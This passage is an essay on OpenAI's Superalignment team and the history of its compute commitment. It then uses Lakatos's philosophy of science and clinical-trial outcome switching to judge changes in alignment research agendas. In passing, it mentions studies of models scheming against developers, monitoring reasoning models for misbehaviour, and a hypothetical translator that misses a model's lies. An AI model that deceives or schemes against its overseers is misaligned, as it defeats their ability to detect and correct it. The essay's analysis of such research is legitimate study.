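If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its supervisor's mistakes would recover none of it.

In almost every setting the student beat its supervisor. On 22 standard language tasks, a GPT-4-level student trained by a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, typically recovered about half the gap. Burns and colleagues then also rewarded the student during training for being confident in its own answers, even when these contradicted the supervisor's labels. For the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

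Results were worse on the other two tasks. On chess puzzles, students with the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap, though it helped to have each model teach a slightly larger one. The third task was predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, which developers rely on to train models such as ChatGPT with human feedback. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Extra training on the chatbot conversations, without the human preferences, added some 10 to 20 percentage points. The task closest to real alignment work gave the weakest result, and Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

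Burns and colleagues also gave two reasons why even the good results might overstate how well the method works. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so imitating a human supervisor's errors may be easier for them than imitating a small model's errors is for today's large models. Christiano and his co-authors had raised the same danger in their report on latent knowledge. The models had also learned from human writing, which contains many human-level answers to questions like those in the tests but no comparable record of superhuman answers. Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept and did not claim to know fully what a solution to superalignment would look like.

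The paper is a good start on one part of the plan, understanding how a model generalizes from its supervisors' teaching to cases they can't judge. It isn't close to producing an automated alignment researcher, but nobody could have expected that after five months.

Other researchers have continued to work on the idea. OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside work on aligning superhuman systems in *Superalignment Fast Grants*. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which Arb Research lists among the outputs of 2025, combines the method with the debate proposals of 2018. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives mathematical bounds on the student's errors. According to its analysis, the supervisor has to be fairly good already, and too much training on the supervisor's labels makes the student worse. Burns and colleagues had seen this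 effect of overtraining in their experiments, where large students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned their supervisors' mistakes.

### The team's closure in May 2024

Sutskever was also on OpenAI's board, and in November 2023 he voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever lost his board seat. On 14 May 2024, he and Leike both announced that they were leaving. According to *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024), OpenAI had by then reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the team, for leaking information, and two other safety researchers had left that year.

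Sutskever gave no sign of a dispute, writing that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". Three days later, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a forum post that collects the announcements, includes his remark that these problems were hard to get right and that he was "concerned we aren't on a trajectory to get there".

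That remark is the closest to a concession in this case, because Leike had helped write the plan. But he was describing the company's priorities, and listed alignment alongside security, monitoring and several other subjects. He did not write that the approach had failed or that four years had been too little time.

On the day of Leike's posts, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts" to help the company reach its safety goals, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit* (2024) paraphrased the statement. It told Axios that the change had begun "weeks ago" (*OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024), which would mean it was not simply a response to the resignations. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then replied to Leike at greater length, promising rigorous testing and, according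 to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*, more safety research "targeting different timescales". Later that month OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body that makes recommendations to the board but does no research of its own.

OpenAI had now explained where the staff were going and how it thought about safety in general, but it had not said whether it still meant to solve superintelligence alignment by July 2027.

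### What became of the 20%

Four days after Leike's posts, Kahn's (2024) Fortune article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received close to the promised amount. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI gave it far less than 20% in its regular quarterly budgets, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. The team still produced the weak-to-strong paper, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

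The six sources were anonymous, and some feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But all six agreed on the main point, which fits what Leike wrote under his own name. Five thought the trouble had got worse after the board crisis, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to argue for its share of compute. The sixth thought the team had been short of compute from the beginning, which would be more damaging to OpenAI because the crisis would then not explain the shortage.

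The promise was also hard to break because nobody had defined it. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each year, 5% in each year, or 1 or 2% for three years with most of it in the fourth. According to a Tech Brew summary, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received about 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware. On a very literal reading, OpenAI could have given the problem that little and still kept its promise by providing the rest before July 2027. But that schedule makes little sense for a four-year research plan, and OpenAI had closed the team by the end of the first year.

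In July 2024 five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said it would, and BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported the promise as 20% for "safety-related research over multiple years". Kwon added that OpenAI had always intended the commitment to cover safety work across the whole company. The next day Altman posted that "as we said last july" OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company" (reproduced by NDTV).

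That is not quite what OpenAI had written the previous July. Spending the compute on aligning superintelligence would satisfy both versions of the promise, but spending it on stopping the current ChatGPT from helping people make poisons would satisfy only the later one. The later promise is easier to keep, so OpenAI had narrowed its commitment. In OpenAI's defence, it had expected many teams to contribute from the start, and the senators had asked about "research on AI safety" in general. But Altman presented the looser wording as the original, and a reader without the 2023 announcement to hand would have no reason to doubt him. To check whether OpenAI kept either version, an outsider would need to know how much compute it had secured by July 2023 and what it counts as safety work.

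### Where the people and the problem went

The evidence partly supports OpenAI's account that it reorganised and the work continued. It reassigned about 25 remaining members of the team and named John Schulman, a co-founder, as scientific lead for its alignment work, although he left for Anthropic that August. Bowen Baker, a main contributor to the weak-to-strong paper, was first author of a 2025 paper on monitoring reasoning models for misbehaviour, which Arb Research lists among OpenAI's outputs. Leo Gao, another contributor, was also still at OpenAI. The same list includes work on training models not to scheme against their developers. Such research mostly concerns existing models, but it bears on the team's original problem. OpenAI had also warned in 2023 that its priorities would "evolve substantially".

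Axios noted that Google and Meta, like OpenAI, had spread their safety staff around, and that all three argued that safety work belongs throughout a company instead of in a silo. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a voice in decisions. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to the companies' argument, but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. A researcher who works beside the people training the next model may well have more influence on it than one in a separate group. But a goal with a date needs somebody responsible for meeting it, and scattered researchers can each do good work while nobody keeps track of the goal.

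A later OpenAI team with a similar name, Mission Alignment, has made Superalignment's history harder to follow. Altman announced the team in September 2024, under Joshua Achiam. OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports, while Achiam became "chief futurist". The team's job was to promote the company's stated mission, that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity. That job did not require anyone to learn how to control a superintelligence, so the team was not a successor to Superalignment, and OpenAI did not abandon the same aim a second time by closing it. Arb Research's 2025 entry on OpenAI lists more than half a dozen safety teams and adds "No named successor to Superalignment".

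Leike also continued working on the problem after leaving OpenAI. The 2025 review lists him as head of Anthropic's Scalable Alignment team. If that team succeeds, it will advance what he set out to do in 2023, but it can't fulfil OpenAI's commitment.

### The automated researcher returns

The most recognisable part of the 2023 plan has returned in another form. OpenAI's leaders are aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*, the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached an earlier stage, an "automated research intern" that handles well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction.

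This resembles the automated alignment researcher of 2023, and some of the same technology would serve both, but the purpose is different. Sutskever and Leike wanted an automated researcher in order to solve alignment, and planned to establish that they could trust it before relying on it. A system that does AI research in general could work on alignment, but it could also work only on making models more capable, so OpenAI could reach its 2028 target without anyone having solved alignment. The target date, March 2028, is also eight months after the deadline by which the automated researcher was supposed to have solved the problem, although a less complete system might help sooner.

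The 2023 announcement is still on OpenAI's website, with no note about what happened to the team or the deadline. MIRI added two dated sentences to its old announcement just because a paper had a new title. OpenAI may still address the goal, and a quick yearly review could miss a statement that already addresses it. But the 2024 explanations and the 2028 target neither withdrew nor renewed the old goal.

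### What an observer can conclude

Nobody has achieved Superalignment's aim or shown that it can't be achieved. The weak-to-strong results were mixed but hopeful, and neither Leike nor Sutskever wrote that the plan was unsound. The closure looks most like the result of losing staff and support, and OpenAI has never said that it withdrew them because the work had stalled.

If the reports about compute are right, OpenAI never tried the plan at the promised scale, and it ended the programme about a quarter of the way through the planned four years. A government or company can therefore learn almost nothing from Superalignment about whether a large, well-funded team could align superintelligence in four years. It can learn something about how hard it is for such a team to keep its resources inside a company that is also racing to release products.

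The public evidence doesn't establish that the closure was a disguised admission that alignment is too hard. Managers might have withheld computing power from the team because they thought its ideas were poor, because they wanted the chips for products, or because its leader had tried to remove the chief executive, and the evidence can't distinguish between these motives. Tech Brew reports that when the New Yorker asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The answer is striking from a company that had once warned of human extinction, but it doesn't settle what OpenAI intends, because the representative may not have known the term.

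It is more certain that OpenAI gave up the arrangement it had announced, a dedicated team with a large reserved share of compute, and that it described the change as a continuation. It is still unclear whether OpenAI also gave up the aim, and the deadline of July 2027 has not passed. OpenAI could settle the matter by then with a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a particular system is safe. Under the standard in the 2023 footnote, the argument would have to persuade researchers outside the company.

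## Lakatos's test for progress in a changing programme

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team before anyone could learn whether the plan was sound. Researchers who have more time to try a plan usually get results that count against it, and then have to decide what to change. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, gave the best-known account of when such a change is legitimate. His main paper on the subject, from 1970, appears in *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978).

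Lakatos was answering Karl Popper, who held that honest scientists specify in advance which result would make them give up a theory. Lakatos thought that scientists seldom do this and are often right not to. When facts contradict a good theory, they look for another explanation or put the problem aside. Lakatos wanted a standard that allowed this stubbornness but could still distinguish a theory that was recovering from one its supporters were propping up.

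### The hard core and the protective belt

Lakatos judged whole research programmes, meaning series of theories that share a "hard core". The core of Newton's programme was his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. Scientists in a programme agree not to blame the core when a prediction fails. Instead, they change something in the "protective belt", the other assumptions they need to make predictions, such as how many planets there are or how the atmosphere bends starlight.

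Logic allows this. If the laws N and the assumptions A together imply that a planet will be at position P, and the planet isn't there, then N or A must be false, but the failed prediction doesn't show which.

To show how far scientists can go in protecting a theory, Lakatos invented an astronomer who finds a planet straying from its calculated path. The astronomer suggests that a second planet, too small to see, is pulling on it, and asks for a grant to build a bigger telescope. When the telescope shows nothing, he suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding the second planet, and when a satellite finds no cloud, he suggests that a magnetic field upset the satellite's instruments. Lakatos partly admired this response, though it sounds like a satire on special pleading, because each excuse gave other people something new to look for.

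Lakatos called a change to a research programme theoretically progressive if the new version keeps the successes of the old one and also predicts some unexpected fact. The change is empirically progressive if some of those new predictions come true. A programme whose changes meet both conditions is progressing, and otherwise it is degenerating. Every change has to add predictions, but observers only need to confirm one now and then.

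In a degenerating programme, scientists change the theory only to catch up with facts they already know. Lakatos's favourite example was Marxism. Its supporters had predicted that the working class would become poorer and that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society, and they explained both failures afterwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he had been a Stalinist in Hungary and later wanted a criterion that would leave Soviet Marxism outside science.

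But Lakatos also called some physics he admired "degenerating". By the early 1920s Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, which had been very successful, was yielding fewer new ideas. Bohr's formula for the light given off by two-atom molecules contained the term m², which did not fit the measurements. His followers replaced it with m(m + 1) only because that did fit. Lakatos called the change "sadly ad hoc". Wave mechanics, the rival theory that displaced Bohr's, later explained why m(m + 1) was correct. A programme can therefore degenerate while its formulas become more accurate, and calling it degenerating does not imply that it is false.

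### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s astronomers could not make the orbit of Uranus agree with Newton's laws, even after allowing for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. Some wondered whether gravity behaved differently so far from the sun. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge each assumed instead that an unknown planet was disturbing Uranus, and calculated where it should be. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle, in Berlin, looked where Le Verrier had told him to and found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position. Le Verrier had the planet's distance from the sun badly wrong, but his prediction gave astronomers their only reason to search that patch of sky.

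In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun moves slowly round, slightly faster than the known planets can explain. The excess is about 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor and amateur astronomer then reported a dark spot crossing the sun, and Le Verrier accepted it as the missing planet, which became known as Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, especially during eclipses. Two Americans thought they saw it in 1878, but nobody could confirm the sighting. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity accounted for the 43 arcseconds without an extra planet.

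The two proposals looked alike when Le Verrier made them, since he used the same method to defend the same theory both times. In 1859 Vulcan may even have seemed more likely to be right, because the method had already worked once and somebody claimed to have seen the planet. Both proposals were theoretically progressive, and only searching could show that one of them was also empirically progressive. Lakatos acknowledged that people can check at once whether a change adds a prediction, but that it may take indefinitely long to learn whether the prediction is true.

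A third rescue looked much worse than either. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that Mercury's orbit would make sense if gravity weakened with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. If the power is 2 + δ, the orbit turns by an extra πδ radians, approximately, on each trip round the sun. Mercury makes about 415 trips a century, so the extra turn is

415 × π × 0.00000016 ≈ 0.00021 radians ≈ 43 arcseconds

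Hall had obviously chosen the number to fit. But the same change has to apply to the Moon, which goes round the Earth about 1,337 times a century, so its orbit should turn by about 139 extra arcseconds in that time. Within ten years, better calculations of the Moon's motion had ruled this out. Hall's change therefore looked like a fudge but still made a testable prediction, which some respectable-looking revisions do not. To tell whether a change is a mere excuse, an observer has to work out what else it implies.

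### Feyerabend's objection and Lakatos's answer

Paul Feyerabend, a friend of Lakatos and one of his sharpest critics, agreed that scientists should often hold on to a theory despite contrary evidence. He argued in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970) that theories can improve and that experiments can mislead. One repetition of a famous experiment on the speed of light gave a result that seemed to contradict relativity, and no one explained it satisfactorily for about 25 years. The evidence may also depend on a supporting science that is not yet developed enough. The first Copernicans to use a telescope, for example, had no adequate theory of how people see through one.

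Feyerabend objected that Lakatos had set no time limit. A programme that seems to be degenerating may be at the start of a long advance, so its supporters can always ask for more time, and the test never obliges them to stop. In a passage that Lakatos quotes, Feyerabend called the standards mere "verbal ornaments". Thomas Kuhn, the historian of scientific revolutions, similarly asked for criteria that scientists could use while a dispute was still going on. Lakatos himself pointed out that the kinetic theory of heat, which explains heat by the motion of molecules, seemed to lag behind its rival for decades before it pulled ahead in 1905, and the leader of any stalled project can cite that example as an excuse to continue.

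Lakatos replied to his critics in "History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions", a paper in the same collection. He thought they had confused judging a programme with telling scientists what to do. Scientists may rationally stay with a degenerating programme until a rival overtakes it, and even afterwards, but he wrote, "What one must not do is to deny its poor public record." Earlier in the paper he required the rivals' scores to be on public display at all times. He compared the stubborn scientist to a gambler, who can rationally play a risky game but cannot rationally deceive himself about the risk.

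This reply makes disclosure part of persisting reasonably. An astronomer still hunting for Vulcan in 1900 was not irrational if he admitted that forty years of searching had produced nothing reliable. He would have broken Lakatos's rule by describing the search as going well, or by announcing a new study of matter near the sun without mentioning the forty years. He could have followed the rule without foreseeing Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit. So Feyerabend was wrong if he meant that the standards rule out nothing, though he was right that they don't tell anyone when to abandon a programme.

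Lakatos also wrote that journal editors should refuse papers in which supporters of a degenerating programme merely reassert their position or reword it to absorb contrary evidence, and that research foundations should refuse to fund these supporters. This seems to go further than his own argument allows, because if nobody can be sure at the time that a programme is finished, editors and funders can't be sure either. Lakatos conceded that these decisions could be controversial and would need common sense and a chance of appeal. Refusing money also creates a practical difficulty, because researchers who expect to lose their grants for reporting a poor score have a strong reason to keep it vague.

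### Judging with hindsight

Lakatos admitted that a programme can be finally judged only in hindsight, and one of his own cases shows how long that can take. Around 1930 physicists could not explain why electrons that escape from certain atomic nuclei carry away varying amounts of energy, usually less than the nucleus has lost. Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unseen particle, later named the neutrino, took the rest. Bohr preferred to give up the rule that energy is exactly conserved. If Pauli was right, the electrons' energies had to have a sharp upper limit. Experiments soon supported this, but Bohr was unimpressed. In 1936 Paul Dirac, another leading physicist, was still making fun of a particle apparently designed to escape notice.

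Bohr changed his mind that year. Lakatos thought this premature by his own standards, and even doubted whether the neutrino programme was progressing between 1936 and 1950. Physicists finally detected the particle in 1956. For a quarter of a century, then, the neutrino could have turned out to be real, like Neptune, or not, like Vulcan, and nobody could have settled the question by studying the form of Pauli's proposal.

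Hindsight matters less for the first half of the test. Pauli could say straight away what his proposal implied about the electrons. A scientist who revises a theory and can't name any new consequence already has a problem, whatever later experiments show. Outsiders can therefore ask early on what new consequences a revision has, although this will catch only the worst revisions.

A programme's hard core is also difficult to identify. Newton wrote his down, but Lakatos conceded that a core usually develops slowly, by trial and error. One of his main examples is the programme of the nineteenth-century chemist William Prout, which had as its core the claim that the atomic weights of pure elements are whole numbers. Lakatos admitted that Prout never set out such a programme. He also thought a historian should include electron spin, which physicists proposed in the 1920s, in Bohr's 1913 programme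 because it fits naturally, even though Bohr may never have thought of it.

A historian who does this and says so in a footnote, as Lakatos recommended, does little harm. People running a live programme could do much more harm with the same freedom, because they could decide after a failure that whatever survived had been the core all along. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team called making AGI go well its "actual goal", it was in effect placing complete reverse-engineering in the protective belt. That may accurately describe what the team always cared about, but an outsider can check it only against something the team wrote before the failure.

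### Laudan on accepting and pursuing a theory

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the American philosopher Larry Laudan dropped the demand for novel predictions and measured progress by problems solved. A theory gains credit for the observations it explains, weighted by their importance, even if people knew about them before the theory existed. It loses credit for observations it gets wrong and for conceptual faults, such as contradicting itself or clashing with another well-supported theory. An unsolved problem counts little against a theory until a rival solves it. On this view, Mercury's orbit became a serious embarrassment for Newtonians in 1915, although they had known about it for more than fifty years.

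Laudan also let the core of a "research tradition", his term for a programme, change gradually, so he didn't have to decide which beliefs were untouchable. Counting problems is difficult, however, because there is no agreed way to weigh one against another, and researchers can improve their tally by splitting an easy problem into five or leaving out a hard one.

His distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it doesn't depend on exact counting. Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, and scientists should accept the one with the best overall record. Pursuing a theory means working on it, and it can be reasonable to pursue the one that is improving fastest even if its record is still poor. Suppose an old theory has solved forty problems and now solves about one a year, while a new theory has solved five, four of them since last spring. A scientist can sensibly rely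 on the old theory for calculations while working on the new one.

Leaders of research agendas often blur the distinction between pursuit and acceptance. "We think this is worth working on" is a claim about pursuit, while "we think this will work" is closer to acceptance. A team can withdraw the second claim and keep the first. Christiano did roughly this when he returned to lead the Alignment Research Center even though he thought its most ambitious goals were unlikely to be met.

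### Programmes that have to deliver something by a date

Lakatos and Laudan were mainly concerned with theories about the world, whereas most alignment researchers are trying to produce a working method by a deadline.

The arrival of dangerous AI systems sets a time limit even if philosophers can't, which partly answers Feyerabend's objection. Nobody came to harm while Mercury's orbit went unexplained for 56 years, but an alignment programme can finish too late however many good predictions its researchers have made. Nobody knows when the dangerous systems will arrive, though, so a team that is running late can adopt the convenient, and possibly correct, belief that AI progress will be slower than it once thought.

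Truth also matters less to engineers than to scientists. Engineers went on designing bridges with Newton's laws after general relativity appeared in 1915 because the laws were accurate enough for bridges. A team might therefore be right to leave a programme that Lakatos would call progressive and take up a duller method that works sooner. That is a fair defence of the move to pragmatic interpretability, and it holds whether or not the older programme was degenerating.

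The largest difference is that engineers can lower their aim. Newtonians kept trying to explain how all the planets move, and Le Verrier did not suggest leaving out Mercury. Lakatos's test compares successive answers to much the same question, so it can't clearly show whether people have made progress when they have changed the question.

Lakatos's test can judge some responses to failure but not others, as the invented Lantern project shows. Its translator misses one lie in ten. If the researchers examine the missed cases and decide that these were "strategic omissions" rather than lies, their success rate rises to 100%, but they have predicted nothing. Lakatos called this a "content-decreasing" reinterpretation, one that removes a contradiction only by changing the meaning of the words. Alternatively, they might suspect that the translator misses lies the model has worked out in a language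 other than English. They could then retrain it on French and German examples and predict that it will catch lies in Japanese, which they left out. If it does, they have a confirmed new prediction, like that of Neptune. If it doesn't, they have at least learned that the explanation was wrong or incomplete. But if they settle for catching nine lies in ten, they have changed no theory, so Lakatos's test doesn't apply.

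Novel prediction remains important for a different reason. Researchers want safety methods that will work on future systems. If a method developed on this year's models works unchanged on next year's, that is good evidence for it. If researchers have to readjust it for every new model, it may still be useful, but each adjustment resembles the m(m + 1) in Bohr's formula.

### Is AGI research degenerating?

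In 2026 an independent researcher argued on an AI discussion forum that AGI research as a whole is a degenerating programme, citing the changing definition of AGI as the main evidence. In this account, AGI first meant human-level ability across the board, measured by the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. When chatbots began to pass informal versions of the test, researchers called it inadequate and proposed graded levels of ability instead. OpenAI then defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Finally, four academics argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence, using a definition that does not require, for example, a body or autonomous action. The researcher concluded that supporters responded to each disappointment by requiring less of AGI.

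Lakatos would probably have agreed if a single group had done this to rescue a failed forecast, but the history doesn't fit very well. OpenAI published its economic definition in its 2018 charter, years before the disappointments that supposedly led to it. Declaring the Turing test inadequate made AGI harder to claim. The essay also cites ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles on which leading models at first scored about 1%, but its designers were critics who wanted a harder test. By early 2026, the best models were solving well over half of the puzzles. Some of that gain may come from training on similar puzzles, but it weakens an argument that treats the 1% as confirmation of a lasting limit.

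The other problem is that the definitions come from different people. A laboratory, an investment firm and four academics don't share a hard core just because they all use the term "AGI", and if one of them defines it more loosely than another, that isn't necessarily a retreat. The essay does better when it states which results would change its writer's mind and gives a probability for each. But the writer also offers a rival theory with five predictions, all marked as confirmed, and most of the evidence for them was public before the essay appeared. Lakatos gave little credit for explaining facts after the event.

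A change in terms does not by itself show that a programme is degenerating. Physicists kept the word "atom", which originally meant something indivisible, after they learned to split atoms, and physics was not in decline. In 2006 astronomers redefined "planet" so that Pluto no longer counted, and no prediction about Pluto's path changed. A new definition is evidence of degeneration when the same people had used the old one to state a prediction, the prediction was failing, and the new definition makes it come true without adding another prediction. If a company forecasts AGI by a certain year and then, as the year approaches, adopts a definition that its existing product already meets, the charge of degeneration would be fair. An observer would need the dated forecast and both definitions to show this.

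## Declared and undeclared change: a test outsiders can apply

Observers of AI research rarely have a dated forecast and an old definition to compare, because no rule requires researchers to keep them. In medicine, by contrast, researchers who test a treatment on patients have to publish beforehand what they will measure, so other people can count how often the plan changed and how often the researchers disclosed the change.

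### How clinical trials register their outcomes

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison, such as a placebo, and then compares the groups on outcomes like deaths or blood pressure. Before the first patient joins, the researchers should describe the trial in a public registry that dates each entry. They name one or two primary outcomes, on which the trial's conclusion mainly depends, and usually a longer list of secondary ones.

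The reason is partly arithmetical. Researchers commonly call a result "statistically significant" if a useless treatment would produce a difference that large in no more than 5% of trials. But a trial that measures many outcomes gives chance many opportunities. If a trial has k outcomes, all independent of one another, the probability that a useless treatment produces a significant difference on at least one of them is

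1 − 0.95ᵏ

When there is no real effect, the chance of at least one statistically significant result at the 5% level is 5% with one outcome and about 51% with 14 independent outcomes. Outcomes in real studies are often related, so the true figure is usually lower. Still, researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the results can often find one that looks good, and readers who see only that outcome will greatly underestimate how likely a fluke was. Dropping, adding or swapping outcomes in this way is called "outcome switching", whatever the motive.

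The rules allow changes. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025) describes a trial whose original primary outcome was death from any cause. Without knowing which patients had received the treatment, its monitoring board noticed that fewer people were dying than expected, so the trial would be too small to detect an effect. The steering committee therefore added a second primary outcome that counted hospital admissions for heart problems as well as deaths, and the published report explained the change.

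CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist that hundreds of journals endorse. The 2010 version asked researchers to report any changes to outcomes after the trial began, with reasons. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) asks them to report important changes to the trial, "including any outcomes or analyses that were not prespecified, with reason". The explanatory document adds that researchers should report when they made a change, because timing affects the risk of bias. Switching outcomes after seeing which patients did better is much more suspect than switching beforehand.

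A reader needs to know what changed in a research agenda, when and why. Researchers declare a change when they date it, compare the new aim with the old one and give a reason.

### What COMPare found in five leading journals

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, tested how well this works on all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT. For each trial, the team found the outcomes the researchers had planned before starting and searched the published report for them, which took between one and seven hours. If a report declared a switch, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported, so its criticism concerned undeclared changes.

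The reports presented 76% of the trials' 97 planned primary outcomes correctly, listed four as secondary outcomes, and left out 19. They included 55% of the 818 planned secondary outcomes. They also contained 365 new outcomes that the researchers had not marked as new, an average of more than five per trial. Of the 67 trials, 58 had at least one discrepancy that broke the CONSORT rule.

Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about each of the 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. *The Lancet* published most of the letters it received, after an average delay of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* accepted theirs as online comments.

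The editors gave various reasons for not acting. The *New England Journal* replied that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which would take them up to seven hours a trial. It and *JAMA* said they lacked space for every planned outcome, although the reports they published included unplanned ones. Editors at *Annals* wrote that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". They had a point, since a plan can be poor and researchers may later find a better one. But CONSORT already allows for such changes, and several editors seemed not to realise that Goldacre's team was objecting only to undeclared ones.

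In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) analysed the replies of 20 trial teams to the 23 published letters. Some denied they had misreported anything. Others said they had not meant to manipulate the findings, or that the discrepancies did not affect the main result. One team mentioned that 13 authors and 44 collaborators had spent almost a decade on the trial. These replies may all be true, but they do not address the complaint that readers had no way of knowing about the changes.

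A stronger objection came from a team that had measured depression and anxiety at several points over two years and thought it unfair to count each point as a separate outcome. Goldacre's team had counted 21 unplanned outcomes in that trial. A reader who hears of 365 added outcomes probably doesn't imagine the same questionnaire at six, nine and twelve months. But the strict count has a purpose, because researchers who may choose the time point afterwards can choose the most flattering one.

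Goldacre's team followed its own rule. It disclosed that it had added two outcomes after its study began, and it acknowledged two coding errors among the 756 discrepancies it had recorded.

A later study suggests that even a careful comparison can miss changes. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) examined 292 trials that German university hospitals had completed between 2009 and 2017. In 161 of them, the researchers had changed a primary outcome at some point, but only two of these trials mentioned it in the published report. Most of the changes were minor, such as a different time of measurement, but 67 trials had a major one, such as a dropped or added primary outcome. Classifying the changes took judgement, and the raters often disagreed at first when they compared reports with registry entries.

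In 41 of the trials, the published report matched the latest registry entry because the change had occurred between earlier versions of the entry. Anyone who compared only those two documents would have missed it. The same can happen with a research agenda if the researchers have rewritten their website, so the comparison has to start from the earliest dated version.

### Preregistered studies in psychology

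Some psychologists now publish their plans before collecting data, a practice called preregistration. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked early papers that the journal *Psychological Science* had marked with a preregistration badge. They could compare 27 studies with their plans. Two followed the plan completely, and in one the researchers disclosed every departure. In the other 24, the researchers departed from the plan at least once without fully disclosing it.

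The disclosures were often simple. One team had planned to test 80 children, recruited an extra one by mistake and reported both numbers. The undisclosed departures mostly concerned rules for excluding participants and the statistical analysis. When Claesen and colleagues asked the researchers about them, some said reviewers had suggested the change, and others said the detail had seemed too trivial to mention. Claesen and colleagues did not treat the departures as evidence of misconduct, and pointed out that following a flawed plan would be bad science. Their sample was small and dated from when preregistration was new to psychology.

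*Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* covers a much larger set of 459 preregistrations and reports that 52% of the studies left out a planned hypothesis and 57% added one. The researchers had expected the added and altered hypotheses to be statistically significant more often than the others, but did not find sufficient evidence of this. The medical evidence gives more reason for suspicion. In a review that Goldacre and colleagues cite, switching favoured significant results in about half the trials where this could be determined. Researchers evidently change plans without saying so for many reasons, so an undeclared change is not enough to establish a motive.

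### Where the comparison with trials breaks down

Medicine and psychology broadly agree that researchers may change a plan but are at fault if they leave readers thinking they did not. The same principle applies to research agendas, but many of the procedures built around it do not.

Nobody registers an alignment agenda, and few agendas have an end point at which somebody must report a result. Many don't have a clear starting point either, because the researchers work out their goals as they go. A commenter on Google DeepMind's announcement of its interpretability pivot argued that for the most important breakthroughs it is "nearly impossible to identify a theory of change for them in advance", and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. If funders required researchers who work this way to register an expected benefit, they would have to invent one, and it would be hard to blame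 them for revising it later.

The Center for Open Science, which promotes preregistration, calls both confirmation and exploration vital to science and worries about readers confusing the two. The distinction is less clear than it sounds, because neither statisticians nor philosophers of science have an agreed formal definition of it (Rubin, 2025).

The harm also differs from that of switching an outcome in a trial, which distorts a probability that a statistician can roughly calculate. When researchers drop the aim of an agenda, there is no such probability to distort, but they harm funders, new recruits and rival teams who still plan around that aim.

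Part of the method still works, because many researchers publish an aim for their agenda, often when they ask for money or staff. An observer can compare that aim with what the researchers later wrote, as Goldacre's team compared reports with registry entries. But this comparison unfairly favors vague plans. Claesen and colleagues gave researchers the benefit of the doubt when a plan was too loose to settle whether they had departed from it, and an agenda whose stated aim is to "make progress on alignment" can never fail the test. An observer should record the lack of a clear aim as a separate finding, not as an aim that the researchers kept.

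### Declared and justified are separate questions

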